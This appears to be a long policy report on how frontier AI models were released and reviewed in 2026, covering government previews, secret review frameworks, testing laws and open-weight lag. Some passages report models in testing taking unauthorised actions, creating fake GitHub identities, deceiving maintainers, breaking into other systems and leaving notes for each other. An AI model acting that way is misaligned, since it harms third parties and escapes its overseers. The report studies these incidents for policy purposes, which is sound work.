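OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but instead announced a limited preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The model came in three sizes, of which Sol was the strongest.

OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while O'Brien's report for the Associated Press described the roughly 20 customers as approved by the administration. The AP's description fits better with what followed, because OpenAI waited for the administration's agreement before releasing the model to the public.

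OpenAI had already used over 700,000 hours of computing time (about 80 years on one Nvidia A100 chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and had hired outside experts to red-team the model. On ExploitBench, the exploit-building test on which Mythos Preview had stood out, Sol did about as well while writing a third as much text, which helps explain the government's interest. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found flaws and some components of an exploit but didn't produce a complete attack on its own.

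OpenAI said in the announcement that it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It complied with the request because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

General release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The two episodes compare as follows:

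| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 26 June, to about 20 organisations |
| What the government did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited preview |
| What prompted it | A company's report of a jailbreak | The model's abilities, before any public use |
| General availability | Restored on 1 July | 9 July |
| Time without public access | 19 days | 13 days after the planned launch |

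### What the preview revealed

OpenAI wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still do their work when safeguards sometimes blocked or delayed their requests. Twenty organisations can provide a fair amount of evidence about this. If each had 50 people who each made 100 requests a day, together they would make 1.3 million requests in 13 days. A fault that appeared in one request out of 100,000 would occur about 13 times, if it arose in the kind of work those organisations did.

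The preview also gave the government time to examine the model. CAISI evaluated it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to Quartz, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Quartz doesn't identify those concerns, and without knowing them or what OpenAI changed, outsiders can't judge whether the 13 days made the model safer or mainly reassured officials.

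In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to deceive the people who maintain software there.

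The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the public versions might not have behaved this way. It also traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Still, no malicious user had asked for the actions. The dispute over Fable 5 was about people misusing the model, and a reviewer who tests only for misuse could easily miss a model that oversteps its instructions.

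### Whether the government had the legal power

The order's licensing clause prevents the agencies from treating section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, but another clause leaves their existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Fable 5. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would immediately frustrate a permitting process that had no plausible basis in statute. The department could cite a statute for export control, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of such controls.

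An 18-day suspension will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic also had reasons to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would have worried that the government could suspend its best product.

The government didn't need to use any legal power with GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the suspension of Fable 5 worked as an implicit threat, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary "in name only". OpenAI hasn't described its decision that way, but it is unlikely to have ignored what had just happened to its main competitor. Sacks's prediction that a voluntary process could become compulsory had largely come true within a month of the signing, through export law and a private request rather than the order itself.

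The same article warns that officials could use such a system to favour friends or punish enemies. An administration might, for example, give one political party's organisation early access before an election and refuse the other's. The worry about retaliation has some basis, because in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

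The White House has consistently denied that it wants this kind of control. King & Spalding, another law firm, quotes a White House post rejecting oversight of AI models as "government overreach". The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order said the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. A list of 20 approved customers is hard to reconcile with that claim, since every company on it gets to use a better model than its competitors.

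### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it. On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People who had heard about the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

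- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and doesn't restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single agency.

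The oddest part of the framework is that it excludes open models, a distinction the order doesn't make. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to an American intelligence agency, but that doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American open models.

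The limits on employees' access reduce the risk that a dangerous model does damage inside the company while officials are still testing it. But employees who can't work with a model for a month may find fewer of its faults and have less chance to repair them. At OpenAI, staff using a model had found failures that the planned tests missed.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This avoids a problem in GPT-4's testing, where outside testers never had the final version. But it leaves developers less time to act on the government's findings and makes it harder for officials to ask for big changes.

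More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised their letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Gold (2026) first reported it in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy gives the largest companies an advantage, because the White House showed the framework to a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

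Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that various smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the division between large and small was not complete. Being left out may help some firms, since they face fewer obstacles while they catch up. But Nolan found that developers of open models feared customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval. The choice of trusted partners may hurt small companies most. A large bank with early access to the best model can repair its systems months before a smaller one, and nobody outside the process knows how to qualify.

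The order requires secrecy for the hacking test but not for the framework. Publishing the deadlines, the confidentiality rules and the criteria for choosing partners would reveal little to an attacker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold them "baffling". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers.

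This makes it hard to follow the reviews of later models. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Such an announcement shows that officials had access, but not whether they tested the model thoroughly, whether it exceeded the threshold or what they asked Google to change.

### Whether Britain tests before or after the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government before the launch. The order makes it uncertain whether that can continue. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that follows the order would give American agencies a covered model up to 30 days before the institute could start testing it.

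Some critics of the May draft had already worried that a 90-day review would prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own testing, according to PPC Land. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the British government did not respond to reporters' questions. Conner's October list included the question of whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments.

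The United States has a reasonable claim to go first. The largest developers are American. Foreign spies would want to steal a model that can break into computers, so limiting the number of early copies reduces the risk of theft. US agencies also need time to protect their networks.

But a second tester adds a lot if it has enough time. Suppose the American and British governments each have a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, independently of each other. Together they have an 84% chance, whether they test at the same time or one after the other. But if the British get only the last two days before release and their chance falls to 10%, the combined chance is 64%, four percentage points higher than the Americans' alone. The institute's results in July suggest that the two testers look for different things.

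The suspension of Fable 5 cut off all users, including citizens of American allies. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power over these models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. The same hosting that allows a developer to withdraw a dangerous model also allows its government to cut off other countries from a useful one.

### Is government review worth the delay?

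There is a good case for having someone other than the developer check a model before release. Developers have commercial reasons to release quickly and can go ahead even after a warning, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Government agencies may also know about threats and weaknesses in national infrastructure that they can't share with a company. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any workable compulsory review would have to be built on a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. Altman offered a commercial reason, telling CNBC that a developer that wants many people to use a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

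In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The disclosures seemed to strengthen the case for review, but a review of nearly finished models would have come too late to prevent the break-ins, which happened while the companies were still evaluating the models. OpenAI's researchers traced the start of one incident to early May, when AI agents in an evaluation began leaving notes for each other. Preventing such incidents would require supervising the testing itself.

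Defenders lost some capability in June, but probably not much. Organisations outside the preview could still use GPT-5.5 and other public models to look for flaws. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers little because weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, defenders also lost little of their ability to find those flaws when Fable 5 went offline.

Mythos 5's partners lost more because the model was better than any public one at proving that a flaw was dangerous. American partners on the approved list waited two weeks. According to Quartz, the model was still available only to a narrow group of American organisations in early July, so Project Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer. A foreign hospital or power company went without the model though it had done nothing wrong, and its attackers might well have had other tools.

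Unpredictability may have done more harm than the delays. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a model like Mythos. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reports. The Brennan Center also points to staffing, noting that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the new test, had lost a third of its staff.

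A company can plan for a 30-day review with known criteria by submitting the model earlier, preparing its partners and arranging its launch around the result, but it can't plan for a Friday call asking it to withdraw a product within 90 minutes. Cautious developers may respond by showing officials more, as Anthropic promised to do. Others may keep their best models for internal use, where the order imposes no requirements.

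The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the test classified. The director of the NSA now has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, to assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

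Independent assessors would add time and expense, though the federation thinks the cost is manageable because these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. In June, an assessor with access to Amazon's report could have run the same requests on weaker models, as Anthropic did, and told the Commerce Department within days whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

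## Proposals to require testing and gradual access by law

By late June 2026, some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation plans were calling his administration's improvised reviews worse than anything President Joe Biden had proposed, according to Politico, as cited in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Biden had only required developers to report their test results. Several of the largest developers have since asked for a law that goes much further.

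### From the pause letter to Amodei's plan

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter mainly concerned training, so a developer could have complied and still released every model it had already trained. It also asked developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed, but no major developer paused. O'Reilly's *Pumping the Brakes on AI* expresses doubt that a voluntary halt was realistic.

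Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government and share the results of red-teaming. The order did not require models to pass the tests, so a developer could report poor results and still release the model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also favoured disclosure at first. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Mythos Preview's hacking ability changed his mind. He now wants compulsory technical tests for frontier models, like those for aircraft, and government power to block or reverse a release.

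On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table is based on Stanton's summary in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

| Principle | What it would mean for developers |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
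| Outside testing | Submit frontier models to government agencies or organisations that the agencies license |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors |
| Pacing | Keep to limits on how fast abilities advance across the industry |

Under the plan, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use through "a well-defined administrative process". That wording addresses Anthropic's complaint about the suspension of Fable 5. The plan doesn't require gradual access, but a regulator that can block a release could presumably require a limited preview first.

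The compulsory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* described a confidential draft bill by Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

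Few of the harms from earlier releases would have met that threshold. Even the nearly 50 mental health crises that the New York Times found among ChatGPT users would have fallen below it, and Grok's fake bikini pictures caused no physical injuries. Amodei's plan is designed for models like Mythos Preview and would leave faults like GPT-4o's flattery to developers, other laws and the courts.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

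*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. David Sacks, who advises the White House, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The term means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public, but in arguments about AI, people often use it to mean that large developers are asking for rules that small ones can't afford.

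The size thresholds in Anthropic's proposal are a good reply to that version of the charge. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside Amodei's June essay, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Startups and university labs would be exempt, and the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

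Amodei also rejects two protections that AI companies would probably want if they wrote the law themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability".

The charge is stronger as a complaint about who writes the rules. Carney (*It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, 2026) argues that the companies don't need to capture the regulations because they are already the "father" of them. The draft bill with the $1 billion threshold came from a company it would regulate. Karpf (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) thinks Amodei's concern cannot be aligned with his self-interest, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

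But Sacks's alternative gives the companies even more power. In CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that safety is the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI is becoming "a panic". If the danger is that Anthropic will set its own pass mark, having no law guarantees that it will. Noah (2026) more sensibly concludes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

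### Approval in phases, as for drugs

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell call this "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and uses the results to decide whether to grant a licence.

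Jacqueline You and colleagues adapted the phases of drug trials for AI tools in hospitals, in *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment of artificial intelligence applications* (2025).

| Phase | Drug | AI tool in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | 20–100 people take it, to find a tolerable dose | The tool runs on old records, or on live data without affecting care |
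| 2. Efficacy | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it works | The tool runs in the live system, with its output mostly hidden from staff |
| 3. Effectiveness | 300–3,000 patients take part, usually in a comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | More staff use the tool, and researchers compare it with existing practice |
| 4. Monitoring | The company and the FDA watch for rare side effects after approval | The hospital watches for declining performance and can update or remove the tool |

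Each phase of drug testing depends on evidence from the one before. The company first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and can start phase 1 after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 2 requires a dose that people tolerated, and phase 3 requires signs that the drug works. The company then submits all its data, and the FDA decides whether to allow sales. The agency can halt a trial at any point. Large trials often also have an independent committee that sees results as they arrive and can recommend stopping. After approval, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

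By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs in clinical trials pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder pass phase 3, so about 6 in 100 pass all three. By contrast, GPT-2, DALL-E 2, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 all reached the public after their restricted stages. Perhaps all four were fit for release, but their developers had never said what test result would have prevented it.

Researchers running drug trials must also name the main outcome before they start, and this rule would transfer well to AI. In the trial of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, a regulator could have made the share of sycophantic replies the main outcome instead of users' approval.

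### Where the comparison with drugs fails

You and colleagues could borrow the phases because a hospital tool has a defined job. If it predicts which patients will need a bed, staff can count how often it is right. A general chatbot has no defined job. The same model might write code in one conversation and comfort a suicidal teenager in the next. Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the product among the main reasons why approval regulation, applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI badly. A regulator could run separate trials for coding, medical advice and companionship, but people would still use the model for purposes the trials hadn't covered.

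Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, whereas a model used for hacking harms people who may never have heard of it. Trials can't measure that harm by sampling ordinary users. Unlike a drug's toxicity, the danger from a model can also increase when someone posts a new way of using it online.

Hosted models also change after release, sometimes several times a year, and a full trial for each update would be impractical. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, along with how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule for chatbots, regulators could approve routine updates in bulk and require a new review when a developer adds internet access or a reward based on users' ratings.

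The FDA can have a drug removed from pharmacies, but an open-weight model effectively can't be recalled once people have copied it. It would therefore make sense to require more evidence before publishing such a model than before releasing a hosted model of the same ability.

Some safety researchers think staging is unnecessary for most releases, because each model is only slightly better than the last. Their argument is reasonable if the developer tests well, leaves a safety margin and monitors misuse, and if the new model does little that public models can't already do. But small steps add up, as they did with GPT-2. Seven releases that each improve an ability by 10% nearly double it. Small updates can also have serious faults, as HH did. A sensible rule would therefore allow minor updates quickly after a check of their behaviour, and reserve long previews for models that exceed a fixed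 level of danger.

### What the law requires before release

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most powerful models. They differ mainly in what a regulator can do after a release.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
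| Developers with the main duties | All developers of such models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before or at release | Notify the Commission, test the model (including by red-teaming), and assess and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework, and a report that summarises risk assessments | Much the same as California |
| Testing by outsiders | Not compulsory | Not compulsory, but the report must disclose any | Not compulsory |
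| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | None | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

In all three places, a developer can release a model without asking permission and give it to everyone on the first day. The developer also chooses most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The EU's ban on nudification apps is a narrow exception, because it requires safeguards against one use.

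The EU's law is the strongest of the three because the European Commission can act against a dangerous model even if its developer has published everything correctly. A voluntary code of practice supplements the law. Developers that sign it send the Commission a safety report by the time a model goes on the market, and normally bring in independent evaluators.

California mainly requires a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine. A cautious framework therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines by the same figures as Anthropic's draft bill: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A decline in how well a chatbot handles self-harm, such as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3 Instant, would not count as a catastrophic risk.

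In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

Gipiškis and colleagues point out that deciding whether a model is safe enough takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that under the AI Act neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral part of that decision alone, and that it should involve finding out what society considers acceptable. Engineers in older industries can often look up an approved threshold in a technical standard, but AI has few such thresholds, so in practice the managers decide.

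### Who would do the testing

Outsiders can improve on a developer's own tests only if they see enough and understand what they see. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

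METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A pass mark would have hidden this disagreement, since both organisations would have rated the risk as low. The disagreement becomes important with the next model, because a safety case that relies on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once those abilities improve.

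The review also shows why access matters. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given six METR staff employee-like access. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could defeat the purpose of the assessment if the report comes out after the model does.

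Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Karpf objects that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. If METR finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a launch. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't change this. It provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

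Legally required testing would help less if developers could choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's June framework asks each developer to engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator". Suppose a model has a serious fault that each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding, independently of the others. A single evaluator assigned by the government would miss it 40% of the time. If the developer could hire three and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report missed the fault would rise to 78%. A law could prevent this by assigning evaluators, or by requiring developers to publish every report they commission.

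Aviation, Amodei's preferred model, shows the risk of delegating safety checks to the companies being regulated. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators will be tempted to delegate in the same way, because the developers employ most of the experts and own the computers.

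*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a shallow audit from a deep one. The lowest is a time-limited check of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's review suggests that deeper audits are worthwhile, but few organisations can do them. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a compulsory scheme would need many more qualified evaluators than those two companies use now.

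### Risky use before or without a release

A law that requires checks only at release does not cover unreleased models. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center, 2026) that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors".

The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 support Toh's argument. They happened during testing, and the targets included the AI company Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States, according to MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. The companies that disclosed the break-ins were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong.

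Current law barely covers AI models before release. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the state can't order them to stop that use.

Amodei's plan would cover internal use, since the risk assessment comes before training and the government could block training too. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days is also aimed at internal use. Anthropic currently waits 14 days before it uses a new model for research on improving later ones, so it is asking for a law much stricter than its own voluntary rule. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment.

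Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, suggests a simpler rule, under which developers could use only publicly released models in their own AI research. This would stop companies from racing ahead in secret and let outsiders examine the models developers use. But it would also give a company a strong reason to release a dangerous model early. Anthropic would have had to either give up Mythos Preview, its best research tool, or make it available to attackers. Inspecting models before internal use seems safer, though it needs inspectors inside the company.

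Governments are even harder to regulate. The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, helps test models for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. This gives the agency a reason to find dangerous abilities, but also a reason to keep using them. Developers' safety reports would reveal little about such use, so legislators and courts would have to oversee it directly.

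### What a delay costs

Delaying a model's release can also do harm. If the model speeds up medical research, people may die because it was released a month later. Amodei, who is asking for slower progress, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The larger the disaster a review might prevent, the more delay it can justify. Suppose a new model would give each of a billion users one cent more benefit a day than the old one. A 30-day review would then cost $300 million. To justify that cost, the review would need a 30% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster, or a 0.3% chance of preventing a $100 billion one. The one-cent figure is invented, but the calculation suggests holding back whole models only for catastrophic risks. For smaller faults, a capped rollout loses less of the benefit.

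Drug regulation also has ways to reduce the harm from delays. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals have become faster. Seriously ill patients can sometimes get a drug before approval if they have no good alternative. An AI regulator could similarly let medical researchers or network defenders use a model while still reviewing its wider release. It would need public criteria for choosing who gets early access, which the federal framework still lacks.

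### Public support and the next Congress

Most Americans accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In the same survey, 72% said independent experts should carry out safety tests. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said development was too fast and 8% said it was too slow.

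People may feel differently about a delay to a product they use, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o. The polls also don't show how long a wait people would accept, or whether they would mind a bank or government agency getting the model first. But they do show a fairly clear preference for independent experts, and no law in Europe, California or New York requires developers to use them.

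Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a testing law would need either many Republican votes or a president who had changed his mind.

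## How long a head start lasts and what institutions do with it

Delaying a release reduces harm only if people use the extra time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation societal adaptation and distinguishes it from attempts to control which AI abilities exist and who can use them, much as climate policy distinguishes building flood defences from cutting emissions.

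### Avoidance, defence and remedy

The framework divides a harm into five stages. A developer creates an ability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and staged release affect the first two stages, and adaptation deals with the rest. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage when it does.

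One example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes emails tailored to particular people to trick them into giving access to a company's systems. In this case, the criminal targets an arms manufacturer and plans to sell its secrets to a foreign government.

| Kind of adaptation | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; punish offenders reliably enough to deter others |
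| Defence | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; let very few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | Keep some false documents among the real ones; discourage people with the necessary know-how from working for the buyer |

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If criminals send $N$ emails, a share $p$ succeed and each success costs $c$, the expected loss is $N \times p \times c$. Suppose that without AI they send 1,000 emails a month, 1% succeed and each success costs $10,000, for a monthly loss of $100,000. A language model lets them send ten times as many, which raises the loss to $1 million. If avoidance halves the number of emails, defence cuts the success rate to 0.3% and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $75,000, less than before the model existed. Defence alone would reduce it to $300,000. These figures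 are invented, and real criminals would change their methods in response.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend choosing such measures through a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. For example, a company might learn from a developer's tests that a new model writes convincing phishing emails and decide that limiting access to files is better value than more staff training. It would then make the change and send its staff fake phishing emails to see how many still fall for them. Staged release helps mainly at the start of this cycle, by revealing the risk early, and gives people time for the remaining steps.

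Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating the cycle. They say a well-informed society may still fail to act because people don't share an understanding of the problem, the responsible institutions lack money or skills, or countries don't coordinate. It took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and societies have much less time to respond to frontier AI.

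### Why a head start ends

Rivals usually catch up first. GPT-5.5 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, and Epoch AI dates its release to 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a competitor can get the same result by continuing to improve its own model, without copying Anthropic's work on hacking.

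Schneier (2026) stressed in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could still block requests and close accounts.

The cost of training a model also falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and no government could supervise everyone able to afford one. Bernardi and colleagues also cite a count of 29 organisations that had already trained models with more computing than GPT-3. Running a model gets cheaper as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within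 about a year.

The head start ends most completely when an open-weight model reaches the same ability. A leak can end it just as completely and much sooner. Meta's Llama leaked a week after researchers got access to it, much as Stable Diffusion had.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between open-weight and closed models in time, by finding the date when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

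The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average is therefore more useful for planning than the figure on any one date. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. By Mozilla's estimate, closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$ times as long as open-weight models can.

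For hacking, the lag is often longer. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, though they warned that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

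| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
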